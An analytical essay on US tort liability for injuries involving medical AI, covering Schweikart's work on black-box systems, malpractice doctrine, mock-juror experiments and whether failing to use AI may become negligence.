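# Scott J. Schweikart and other legal scholars on liability for medical AI

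## How a malpractice claim works and where Schweikart says AI breaks it

Liability for medical AI concerns who must pay when a patient is injured and an AI system had a part in the care. Doctors use these systems to read scans, estimate patients' risks and choose drugs. In the United States, these injury claims fall mostly under tort law, the largely judge-made state law that lets an injured person sue for compensation. Its rules developed around human conduct, and legal scholars disagree about how well they fit cases where the bad advice came from a machine.

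Suppose an AI system examines a woman's mammogram and reports no sign of breast cancer. Her radiologist accepts the report and sends her home. A year later, another doctor finds a tumor that was visible on the original image, and by then it has spread. In *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) pose a similar case and ask whether existing law can handle it.

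### What the patient has to prove

The woman's most obvious claim is medical malpractice, which means negligence by a health professional. She has to establish four things:

- The radiologist owed her a duty of care, which is rarely in doubt once a doctor has taken on a patient.
- The radiologist breached that duty by falling below the standard of care.
- The breach caused her harm, so that proper care would have led to a better outcome.
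- She suffered an injury for which a court can award damages.

Much of the argument in a case like hers would be about breach, which means failing to meet the standard of care. That standard is the care the law requires of a competent physician in the same specialty and circumstances. A mistake alone is not a breach, because competent radiologists miss tumors too. So the woman must show that a reasonable radiologist would have acted differently, not just that the AI was wrong and her doctor agreed with it.

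Judges and jurors do not know enough medicine to decide that on their own, so courts require testimony from qualified physicians. These experts tell the court what it was reasonable to expect of a doctor, given the medical knowledge of the time. Sullivan and Schweikart explain that the experts may draw on clinical literature, medical societies' guidelines and statements by the Food and Drug Administration, the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices. Courts give most of the weight to what doctors customarily do. This is a problem for any new technology, because an expert can hardly describe the custom for a tool that few colleagues have used.

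The woman might also sue the hospital that employs the radiologist (vicarious liability) or the company that made the AI system (products liability). Each of those claims has its own requirements.

### The scholars

Scott J. Schweikart addressed these problems in two articles. He wrote the first, in 2019, with Hannah R. Sullivan for the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, a journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group. According to a notice at the end of the article, the authors' views are not necessarily the AMA's. Schweikart wrote the second, longer article alone and published it in 2021. By then he was a senior research associate at the AMA and the journal's legal editor.

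Schweikart relies heavily on W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor who had been writing about "black-box medicine" since 2015. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price and two other health law scholars, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen, urge physicians to understand the algorithms they use and professional organizations to evaluate them. The law professors A. Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau considered the effects malpractice law will have once machines diagnose better than doctors.

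### Schweikart's diagnosis

Schweikart begins by explaining how medical AI works. Much of it relies on neural networks. Developers give such a network a large set of examples instead of diagnostic rules, and it adjusts its internal connections until its outputs fit the examples. It can then classify a tumor from a brain MRI, but it doesn't list reasons for the classification, because what it has learned is spread across thousands of simulated neurons in dozens or hundreds of layers. Here, a "black box" is a system whose reasons for a recommendation nobody can state in a form its users can check. Price stresses that this need not involve any secrecy, since the relationships the algorithm has found may be too complex to write down.

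The first difficulty Schweikart (2021) raises in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?* is that nobody can tell whether an AI's reasoning was sound without knowing how it reasoned. He asks how a patient could then establish a breach of duty.

The question treats the AI system's conduct and the radiologist's as the same thing. An AI system owes the patient no duty because, as Schweikart points out, courts do not treat machines as legal persons. The breach that matters in a malpractice claim is the radiologist's. A jury does not need to learn why the network missed the tumor to decide whether a competent radiologist would have relied on the report, much as it could judge a doctor who trusted a faulty laboratory test. Opacity still matters, because a doctor who sees no reasons has less to check, and Schweikart is right that this makes it hard to say when a doctor should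 rely on the machine. He also cites the investor Vijay Pande's reply that human intelligence is a black box too, since people can defend a conclusion without knowing how they reached it. But a lawyer can at least question a doctor under oath.

The next difficulty Schweikart raises is causation. The patient must show that she would have escaped the harm had the doctor acted properly, and also that the breach was the "proximate cause" of the harm. Schweikart relies on an article by Yavar Bathaee, who describes the test for proximate cause as whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. Bathaee argues that even the creator of a black-box system may be unable to foresee what it will do, in which case a court can hardly expect anyone else to. Schweikart infers that assigning liability can become "exceedingly difficult".

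This step seems to me the weakest of the diagnosis.

American courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and seldom whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it happened. Even if nobody can predict which mammograms a system will misread, everyone involved knows that it will misread some and that a missed cancer can kill. Bathaee's argument is stronger when a system causes a kind of harm that its makers and users had no reason to expect.

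Schweikart also raises the problem of control, citing the legal scholar Matthew Scherer. People working on one component of an AI system may be far apart, and separate components may be made in different places and at different times without anyone coordinating them. The hospital and the doctor who use the finished system also have some control over it. Sullivan and Schweikart add that all of these parties have less control as the system becomes more autonomous, and they repeat Scherer's worry that it may be unfair to blame a component's designer who had no part in making the finished product. But cars also contain parts from many companies, and Schweikart quotes Scherer's remark that courts worked out long ago how to divide liability among those companies. Scattered development makes a lawsuit longer and more expensive, but it makes one impossible only if nobody can trace the error to a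 component, which is again the problem of opacity.

Schweikart distinguishes errors caused by developers and users from those inherent in machine learning. A system may fail because its developers trained it on poor data, or because a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in the data. He cites an estimate that information on race and ethnicity is missing or wrong in more than 30 to 40 percent of the records at most American medical centers. A patient's lawyer could in principle prove errors by developers or users from training records and purchasing decisions, even if no one could explain how the network works.

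### Why the accident does not speak for itself

Under the old tort doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a court may infer negligence from the kind of accident that occurred, even if the patient cannot show exactly what went wrong. The textbook example is a sponge that a surgical team leaves inside a patient. Sponges do not ordinarily stay behind unless someone on the team was careless, so the patient does not need to reconstruct the operation.

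Schweikart considers the doctrine a possible way around opacity but finds two obstacles. First, the accident must be of a type that ordinarily happens through the negligence of people in the defendant's position. Brandon Jackson, whom he quotes, doubts that a patient can show this when the harm is rare and nobody can explain or trace it, since there is then no ordinary course of events to reason from. Second, courts tend to infer negligence against whoever had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, but several developers, a hospital and a doctor may share control of an AI system.

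The mammogram case shows a further limit. Radiologists miss tumors fairly often, even when they are careful, so a miss alone is weak evidence of negligence. The doctrine would help more if a hospital had, for example, connected the system to the wrong patient's images. Schweikart's doubts therefore hold for most diagnostic errors, though partly because diagnosis is uncertain with or without AI.

Schweikart also briefly discusses informed consent, the doctor's duty to tell a patient about the material risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment. Price had remarked that it is hard to imagine what "informed" means when no one knows exactly how a recommendation was made. Cohen, writing alone, compared the problem with older disputes over doctors who hid their inexperience, let a substitute do part of the work or had a financial interest in the treatment. A patient whose doctor never told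 her that an AI system helped choose her operation might bring a similar claim, even if the recommendation was right.

### From "necessary" to "likely"

Sullivan and Schweikart concluded in their 2019 article that current legal models are "insufficient" for injuries from black-box AI, and that new ones are "necessary" if the law is to be fair and predictable. Their examples were AI personhood, which would let patients sue an insured AI system directly, and common enterprise liability, which would make the companies behind a system share liability without proof of which one was at fault. They also discussed a modified standard of care for doctors, but did not include it in their closing sentence.

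Two years later Schweikart instead predicted "some mix" of AI personhood, common enterprise liability and a new standard of care. He called the new standard, which would include a duty for doctors to investigate the AI tools they use, possibly the most natural of these solutions. Courts can make that change case by case, as they have for earlier technologies, whereas personhood would be a much larger departure from existing law. In 2019 he and Sullivan had also written that products liability would cover an AI system's hardware but not its software. In 2021 he acknowledged arguments on both sides.

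Schweikart still held in 2021 that if tort law fails to adapt, many claims will not be viable because causation will be "impossible to demonstrate". He thought the choice of remedy should depend on society's priorities, following Gerke, Cohen and their co-author Timo Minssen, who had argued that the best liability rules depend on what one takes the problem to be. Someone worried about dangerous AI may want to keep malpractice law as it is, while someone who thinks AI improves care overall may worry more that fear of lawsuits will keep doctors from using it.

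### What has happened in court

Schweikart wrote when there was almost no case law on medical AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and Neel Guha, then a student of law and computer science there, carried out the first large check of his analysis. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), they reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software. They included conventional software and injuries outside health care because so few decisions involved AI.

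The health cases fell into three groups. The first involved failures in software for managing care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs alleged that a confusing interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not, and the court upheld the claim. In the second group, patients sued after doctors used software to help decide on care. The third involved software inside devices, such as an infusion pump that delivered a lethal dose of morphine after someone made an error reprogramming it.

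Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect. They had to show how and why the software had produced an error, not just that it had. This finding, which concerns claims against developers, is good evidence for part of Schweikart's diagnosis. Claims against doctors face a different obstacle, according to Mello and Guha, because an algorithm may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others. This makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted its output for a particular patient.

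The review is a limited test of black-box AI. It covers judicial decisions, so it does not count patients who settled or never sued. Most of the software was not AI, and courts did not seem to distinguish AI from other software. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello described the signals from courts about AI specifically as "pretty faint".

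One of the cases, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, resembles the mammogram example, and short accounts of it tend to mislead. The Alabama Supreme Court decided it in May 2023, and the opinion is available on Justia. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic for heart screening in 2015, some months after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff ran several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a Texas company whose software marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". His heart ultrasound measurements came back normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner essentially told him that he had a clean bill of health. He died weeks later of an arrhythmia caused by a different congenital heart condition.

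His widow sued the company, the clinic and its two doctors. Mello and Guha write that the case could go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinized the software's output. But the supreme court reversed on procedural grounds, because the trial judge had thrown out the negligence claims against the doctors although they had never asked for that. It did not decide whether the doctors had been careless.

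HeartWise defeated the negligence claim against it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes this to a licensing agreement that left final medical decisions to the doctors. The agreement was important, but the court had other reasons. The widow had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate screening rules, and she had no evidence of either. Her own cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old man. The court also revived her fraud claim, which was based on HeartWise's advertising.

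Opacity played no part in any of this, because the software applied preset screening protocols that an expert could have examined. The court also accepted that a material mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient, contrary to what Bathaee's argument would suggest. The widow's negligence claim against the company still failed because she neither alleged a specific error nor offered evidence of one.

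More recent lawsuits have not yet settled the point. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes suits over insurers' algorithms and consumer health apps as generally at an early stage, with no findings on the merits. One of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot and a young user. The judge let products liability claims proceed over alleged design defects such as missing age verification. A plaintiff can identify a defect of that kind without explaining the model's reasoning.

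Suits over surgical devices have raised mostly preliminary questions. Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) concerns a woman in Texas who says that AI-guided surgical tools gravely injured her. In February 2026 the two sides were still fighting over the exchange of evidence. Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026) reports that in July a federal judge in Mississippi cut back a man's claims against the maker of a surgical guidance robot because he had not cited the state's products liability statute, but let him amend them.

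The record supports Schweikart on one point but leaves the larger one open. Plaintiffs have lost claims against software makers because they could not say what was wrong with the software, and a neural network makes that harder. But none of the health cases that Mello and Guha describe by name failed because nobody could explain an AI system's reasoning, and a claim against a doctor does not ordinarily require that explanation. For now, the people treating the patient are still easier to sue. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told an audience in New York that health care providers are still the liable party in most states when a patient is harmed, whether or not they used an AI tool.

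## Is a doctor negligent for following or rejecting the AI's advice?

The radiologist in the mammogram example followed an AI system's wrong advice, but a patient might also sue a doctor for rejecting advice that was right. In 2019, Price and colleagues worked out how malpractice law would treat each combination. They used the example of a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer, which Price, Gerke and Cohen retold in 2024 as a choice between two migraine drugs.

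### The migraine example

A doctor is treating a new patient with chronic migraines. The standard treatment, which the three scholars call Oldrug, has moderate side effects. Newdrug is approved only for cancer patients. Observational studies suggest it may reduce migraines dramatically, but its side effects can be severe, so prescribing it for migraine falls outside the standard of care.

The doctor enters the patient's details into the electronic health record, and an AI system built into the record recommends one of the drugs. In this simplified example, the right drug heals the patient and the wrong one leaves her injured.

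| AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | Patient receives | Result | Is the doctor liable under current law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldrug | right | follows it | Oldrug | healed | No |
| Oldrug | right | rejects it | Newdrug | injured | Likely |
| Oldrug | wrong | follows it | Oldrug | injured | Probably not |
| Oldrug | wrong | rejects it | Newdrug | healed | No |
| Newdrug | right | follows it | Newdrug | healed | No |
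| Newdrug | right | rejects it | Oldrug | injured | Probably not, but this may change |
| Newdrug | wrong | follows it | Newdrug | injured | Likely, but this may change |
| Newdrug | wrong | rejects it | Oldrug | healed | No |

Four of the patients recover and have no injury to sue over. Two more do badly on Oldrug, but their doctors gave standard care, so there was no breach. Newdrug injures the other two. One of their doctors overrode the AI and the other followed it, and both are likely to be liable. The last column can be filled in from the drug and the result alone, without the first three columns.

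### Why it pays to use AI only for confirmation

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of every 100 cases in which it recommends Newdrug. A doctor who always follows that advice injures ten patients, all of whom have a good malpractice claim. If she always prescribes Oldrug instead, 90 patients are injured, but none is likely to win a lawsuit. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would therefore ignore the AI whenever its advice departed from ordinary care.

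In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley quotes Price, Gerke and Cohen's 2019 conclusion that the safest legal use of medical AI is as "a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". Such a tool can still save time by bringing up the standard treatment and the guidelines behind it. But an AI system that is better than doctors will sometimes recommend something different from what they would choose, and a hospital has less reason to buy one if its doctors are afraid to follow those recommendations.

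Gerke gave the same advice six years later in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), calling confirmation the safest use of AI "for now". She also told the magazine that doctors can shield themselves by following the standard of care, which may discourage them from relying on correct AI advice that departs from it.

Liability may also affect whether a doctor consults the AI. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, built a mathematical model of a doctor who considers fees and possible lawsuits as well as the patient's health. When she is nearly certain of the right treatment, she may run the AI, collect the fee and disregard the output, since it will probably agree with her. She may avoid the AI when she is less certain, because a contrary recommendation could count against her. Greater accuracy can make her less willing to use it for some patients, because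 ignoring an accurate system carries a higher expected liability. The model assumes that a patient's lawyer can use the AI's recommendation as evidence, whereas in the migraine table the recommendation makes no difference.

### The outcomes that may change

Price, Gerke and Cohen expect the law to change for two of the eight outcomes, both in cases where the AI recommends Newdrug. If doctors come to accept the AI as a proper basis for treatment, a doctor who follows its wrong advice could defend herself by pointing to that practice, and a doctor who rejects its correct advice could be negligent. They think the first change is much more likely in the short term, partly because courts protect doctors who keep to an older practice that a respectable minority still accepts.

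Until then, the first doctors to depart from standard care on the AI's advice take the greatest legal risk. Acceptance will come at different times for different tools and specialties, so this period will probably have no single end date. Here too, courts will mostly look to what doctors customarily do.

Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the surgeons did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. They generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI. Eighteen surgeons are too few to establish a custom, but their answers fit Gerke's description, also in Medical Economics, of a "transition zone". She says physicians and hospitals bear the burden of liability under current law.

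### Schweikart's duty to investigate

Dai and Singh also model a rule under which the AI's recommendation replaces the standard of care, so that a doctor who departs from it is liable for any resulting harm. They list Sullivan and Schweikart among its supporters, but Schweikart's 2021 proposal is more modest. He expects the standard of care to require doctors to find out how an AI tool was developed, what risks it carries and whether it suits their own patients. A doctor who has done this research may still disagree with the tool.

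Schweikart takes the idea from two earlier writers. Price, writing alone, suggested that how much a doctor checks should depend on the risk of the treatment. A doctor might need no particular inquiry before following a black-box recommendation of aspirin or extra monitoring, but might need some validation before giving a high dose of a powerful drug or withholding one that the patient would otherwise receive. By that measure, a doctor should check the migraine AI more carefully when it recommends Newdrug than when it recommends Oldrug. Relying on a system that clears a mammogram is also risky, even though the system only recommends doing nothing.

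Michael Greenberg, writing about malpractice and new medical devices in 2009, thought the standard of care might require a doctor to read all the clinical trial information on a device, follow its label and get training where appropriate. Schweikart applies this to AI and adds his concern about unrepresentative training data.

When nobody can inspect the AI's reasoning, such a duty can mostly require doctors to seek evidence about the tool's record. Price recommends looking for independent validation of the results and for qualified developers. Before trusting a recommendation of Newdrug, the doctor could ask whether anyone outside the company had tested the system on migraine patients, or whether most of its data on the drug came from people with cancer. She can ask these things without understanding the network, but she needs a vendor willing to answer. David Simon, a law professor interviewed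 for *The new malpractice frontier*, advises doctors to be cautious about adopting a tool before they have seen how it was validated.

This evidence shows how the system performs on average. Even if it is right nine times in ten, the doctor doesn't know whether it is right about the patient in front of her. Schweikart quotes the lawyers Danny Tobey and Allie Cohen, who ask of this problem, "Is the machine malfunctioning or is it seeing further?" Research into the tool can help the doctor judge how worried to be, but it will rarely answer that question.

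Price, Gerke and Cohen agree that courts will eventually have to decide how a careful doctor uses AI. They think it would be unusual for a court to require doctors to follow AI blindly. In their example, a system recommends a very high dose of thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient's mild nausea. They leave open whether doctors who can't examine a system's reasoning must at least examine how it was developed and validated, but Schweikart says they must.

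But Schweikart's duty to investigate doesn't settle the difficult cases in the table. Suppose a doctor investigates the migraine AI thoroughly, follows its recommendation of Newdrug and injures the patient. She has done nothing wrong if the investigation counts as a defense, but she is still liable for prescribing a nonstandard drug if it is an extra requirement on top of ordinary care. Schweikart does not say which he means. If a doctor instead investigates, finds the system excellent and then rejects its correct advice, her own research could become evidence against her.

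The duty may also have little effect on a doctor who never investigates, because her patient would have to prove that a proper inquiry would have led to different treatment. If the tool had a good record, the inquiry might only have reassured the doctor.

### What mock jurors think of the doctor's choice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how ordinary people judge doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults. They analyzed 1,356 responses after excluding the other participants, most of whom had failed comprehension checks. Including everyone did not change the pattern of results.

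Each participant read one of four stories, adapted from the 2019 article, about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. The stories match the four rows of the migraine table that end in injury. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher scores meant less risk of liability.

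Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. They also recruited German laypeople and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. These are the average ratings:

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Care given | Tobia and colleagues: US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues: US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues: German physicians |
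|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest rating, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

The Americans surveyed in 2020 gave doctors credit for following the AI as well as for giving standard care. They even rated the doctor who accepted the nonstandard dose somewhat above the one who rejected it. If they had reasoned as Price, Gerke and Cohen say courts do, they would have rated both doctors who gave the standard dose well and both who gave the nonstandard dose badly. *Inside AI malpractice law* describes the result as approval for following a "correct" recommendation, but the doctors who followed the AI in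 these stories received bad advice.

The later results are weaker. Among Americans in 2023, the gap between the best and worst ratings was 0.71 points, down from 1.90, and accepting or rejecting the nonstandard dose made no significant difference. Tacconelli and colleagues still see the same basic pattern. Their data support the claim that jurors do not judge a doctor more harshly for following unusual AI advice, but not the claim that they prefer her to a doctor who rejected it. The German physicians rated accepting the nonstandard dose about as highly as accepting the standard one. Their ratings are relevant because American courts depend on physicians to explain the standard of care, though these physicians came from four German academic hospitals and may not think like American expert witnesses.

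Price, Gerke and Cohen replied to the original experiment in the same issue. They praised its design and accepted that AI use might already be closer to the standard of care than people think. But they pointed out that very few civil cases reach a jury, because most settle and a judge can end a case before trial if no reasonable juror could find for the patient. A doctor who rejected the nonstandard dose and gave the standard one would probably win such a ruling, even though participants gave her the second-lowest rating. Jurors who do hear a case receive instructions from the judge and deliberate together, so individual ratings are a poor guide to verdicts. The ratings can still affect settlements, because lawyers bargain with a possible verdict in mind.

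The reply is convincing about the doctor who gave standard care. It is less convincing about the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice, because a judge is less likely to end that case early in her favor. If she can find an expert to defend her decision, a jury may decide the case, and the jurors' tolerance could help her. Jurors' intuitions are therefore more likely to help a doctor who followed the AI than to hurt one who gave standard care.

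### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

A radiologist has no default option like Oldrug. She either reports an abnormality or doesn't, and experts can disagree about whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. A judge will find it harder to end such a case before trial, so jurors' reactions matter more.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor there. More than 1,300 participants read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In one version, no AI was involved. In the others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

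In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected the radiologist only a little, while disagreeing with it hurt her considerably. Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. Among those who knew how often its all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed.

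In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and four colleagues then varied how the radiologist worked. They recruited 282 participants and used what Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes as the same hypothetical case. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 percent if she reviewed it twice, although she reached the same wrong conclusion either way. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

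These results give some support to Schweikart's idea that doctors should investigate their tools, since a doctor can learn an AI's error rates without understanding the network. But the participants received the rates as evidence about the AI. The experiment did not test whether they would think better of a radiologist who had looked up the rates beforehand.

Real jurors might also see less of the AI's output than these participants did. Simon doubts that courts will soon admit an AI result as proof of what the standard of care required. But a radiologist's lawyer might still struggle to exclude the result altogether, because it also shows what information the radiologist had when she made her decision.

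## When does failing to use AI become negligence?

Suppose instead that the radiologist read the woman's mammogram without AI and missed a tumor that an AI system on the market would have flagged. If most radiologists still work that way, the traditional rule protects this one. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predict that this protection will end once AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a given kind of diagnosis, because malpractice law will then require doctors to use it. They think the law will later encourage hospitals to leave the doctor out altogether, which they consider dangerous.

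Their test of "demonstrably better" is fairly strict. The AI must miss significantly fewer cases of disease without raising more false alarms, raise significantly fewer false alarms without missing more disease, or improve on both. They concede that a court might also prefer a system that misses far fewer cancers but raises a few more false alarms, though they leave that case aside. They also assume that the AI replaces a specialist who works away from the patient, such as a radiologist or pathologist, while another doctor still treats her.

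### A tugboat without a radio

The argument starts from a shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1928 a storm off the Atlantic coast sank barges under tow. The tugboats had no working radios, so their crews did not hear the weather warnings. Some tugs carried radios at the time, but no general custom required them. In 1932 the federal appeals judge Learned Hand found the tugs at fault anyway. He reasoned that a suitable radio was cheap and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

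Hand put the idea more exactly in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident it would prevent (P) multiplied by the loss from that accident (L), or B < P × L.

In an invented example, an AI review costs $20 a scan and prevents two missed cancers in every 1,000 scans, and each missed cancer causes a loss of $100,000. P is then 0.002, and P × L is $200. Each $20 review saves $200 in expected losses, so omitting it looks negligent. But if the AI also sends 50 healthy women in every 1,000 for biopsies that cost $4,000 each, the cost rises to $220 a scan, which is more than the review saves. So it matters that Froomkin and colleagues assume no increase in the other type of error.

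### Custom as a defense

American courts have applied Hand's reasoning to many industries, but for most of the twentieth century they made an exception for medicine. A doctor could defend herself by showing that she had done what doctors customarily do. At first she had to match only the doctors in her own or a similar community, but specialists must now generally meet a national standard. Courts have also become less deferential to custom. Froomkin and colleagues quote a 2000 survey by the law professor Philip Peters, who found that a dozen states had expressly rejected deference to medical custom and another nine had begun to judge doctors by what a reasonable physician would do.

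The most dramatic departure was *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A 32-year-old woman lost her sight to glaucoma, which her ophthalmologists had not tested for. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still held the doctors negligent, because the test was cheap and the harm severe. Froomkin and colleagues call the decision a "harbinger of things to come", though they acknowledge that no other court followed it directly.

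Froomkin and colleagues also point to X-rays. They quote a history saying that courts came "very quickly" to require them for suspected fractures, but the cases they cite suggest a slower change. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and in 1910 a Washington court still accepted that doctors used them only as a matter of extreme care. Doctors who didn't use X-rays in those early years therefore ran little risk of liability. In 1928 an Oregon court allowed a claim over the failure to X-ray an injured eye, and Froomkin and colleagues describe the duty to X-ray injuries as clearly established by 1961.

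Their example of the automated defibrillator is a better guide to how fast a standard can change now. It became the standard of care for first responders in 1988, when an American Heart Association working group endorsed it, about ten years after the first articles on its clinical use. AI could spread even faster, because a hospital that already takes digital scans can send them to a remote system without buying a new machine.

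But courts can also adopt a technology too early. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labor would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies cast doubt on those benefits, yet patients kept winning malpractice verdicts over the monitoring. An AI system that does well in its first trials but worse in ordinary hospitals could leave doctors in the same position.

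### The new restatement

Since 2019 the case against custom has gained the support of the American Law Institute, an influential private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. The institute publishes "restatements" of judge-made law that courts often cite but need not follow. In May 2024 its members approved the first one devoted to medical malpractice, which is now on sale as a volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*.

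Under section 5, a doctor gives reasonable care if her peers would regard what she did as competent in the same situation. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, explains that custom is still relevant evidence but no longer binds the jury, as it did under the old rule, and that patients can challenge an obsolete practice even if most doctors follow it. Under an early draft, custom presumptively set the standard. The drafters removed that language after objections, mainly from the plaintiffs' side, but kept comments describing prevailing practice as usually competent.

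This weakens the role of custom, but it doesn't go nearly as far as Hand's formula. A jury may not simply compare the price of an AI review with the cancers it would catch. The patient ordinarily needs an expert to testify that competent radiologists regard unaided reading as inadequate. The expert could say so before most radiologists had bought the software, if professional opinion had changed before practice did. Under the restatement, the resources available to the doctor are part of the circumstances, so she could reply that her clinic could not afford the software.

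Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) gives two further reasons for caution. The restatement's commentary calls *Helling* "anomalous", and under section 6, a doctor can use an authoritative practice guideline to show that she met the standard of care, but a patient cannot use one to prove that she violated it. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI predicted in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that patients harmed by a failure to use AI will be able to sue once professional groups' guidelines on the standard of care address it. But where courts follow section 6, a guideline alone will not prove a violation, although it may well persuade the experts who testify.

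The effect on malpractice cases is still uncertain. In March 2025 the blog found no reported opinions examining the new standard. The ALI Adviser reported in April 2026 that the US Supreme Court had since cited the restatement, but in a First Amendment case. Juries may also slow the change. Peters reports that doctors win about half of the jury trials that independent medical experts think the patient should have won.

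A patient would also have to prove that the AI would have caught her tumor. Froomkin and colleagues mention in a footnote that this might require an exact copy of the system as it was on the day of the diagnosis. With a mammogram, her lawyer could run the stored image through that version of the software, if the company had kept it.

### Doctors who hold out

Price, Gerke and Cohen doubt that the law will force doctors to defer to AI in the foreseeable future. They rely partly on the respectable minority doctrine, also called "two schools of thought", which protects a doctor who follows a practice that a reputable minority of the profession accepts. If most radiologists adopted AI, those who preferred to read scans without it could claim this protection.

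Froomkin and colleagues had already written in 2019 (footnote 164) that this defense would not generally protect doctors who simply refuse to modernize when a new technique is demonstrably better. It applies when the medical literature or the experts disagree about which approach is best.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. While good radiologists still dispute whether a given AI system works on their patients, using it and not using it can both be respectable practices. That dispute may last for years because a system can perform well at one hospital and badly at another. Once it ends, radiologists who still don't use the system lose the defense. Until then, the number of supporters they need depends on the state. Douglas Brown's *Panacea or Pandora's Box* (1993) describes three competing tests, including Pennsylvania's requirement of a "considerable number" of respected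 and recognized experts.

Schweikart also expects the standard of care to move toward AI. In a footnote, he cites a warning by the lawyers Tobey and Cohen that failing to adopt an AI's recommendation may soon create new liability, and adds that doctors could become liable because the standard had shifted to include the AI. But he doesn't argue that the law will go too far. He writes mainly about "augmented" intelligence, systems that assist a doctor who still makes the decisions, so he hardly discusses removing the doctor. He also assumes that doctors will remain able to judge the AI tools he says they have a duty to investigate.

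### Is AI already better?

The best evidence on AI in mammography comes from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

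On detection, the result meets the test that Froomkin and colleagues set, but the better performer was a combination of radiologists and AI. Froomkin and colleagues had anticipated this, and wrote that such a combination should become the standard of care in the ordinary way unless it cost too much. In Sweden it may save money, since interim results from the trial showed 44 percent less reading work for radiologists, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. An American hospital would save less, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there. The trial is a strong reason to give radiologists AI, but a court could not use it to judge whether AI should replace them.

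In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compares its system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. The AI was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

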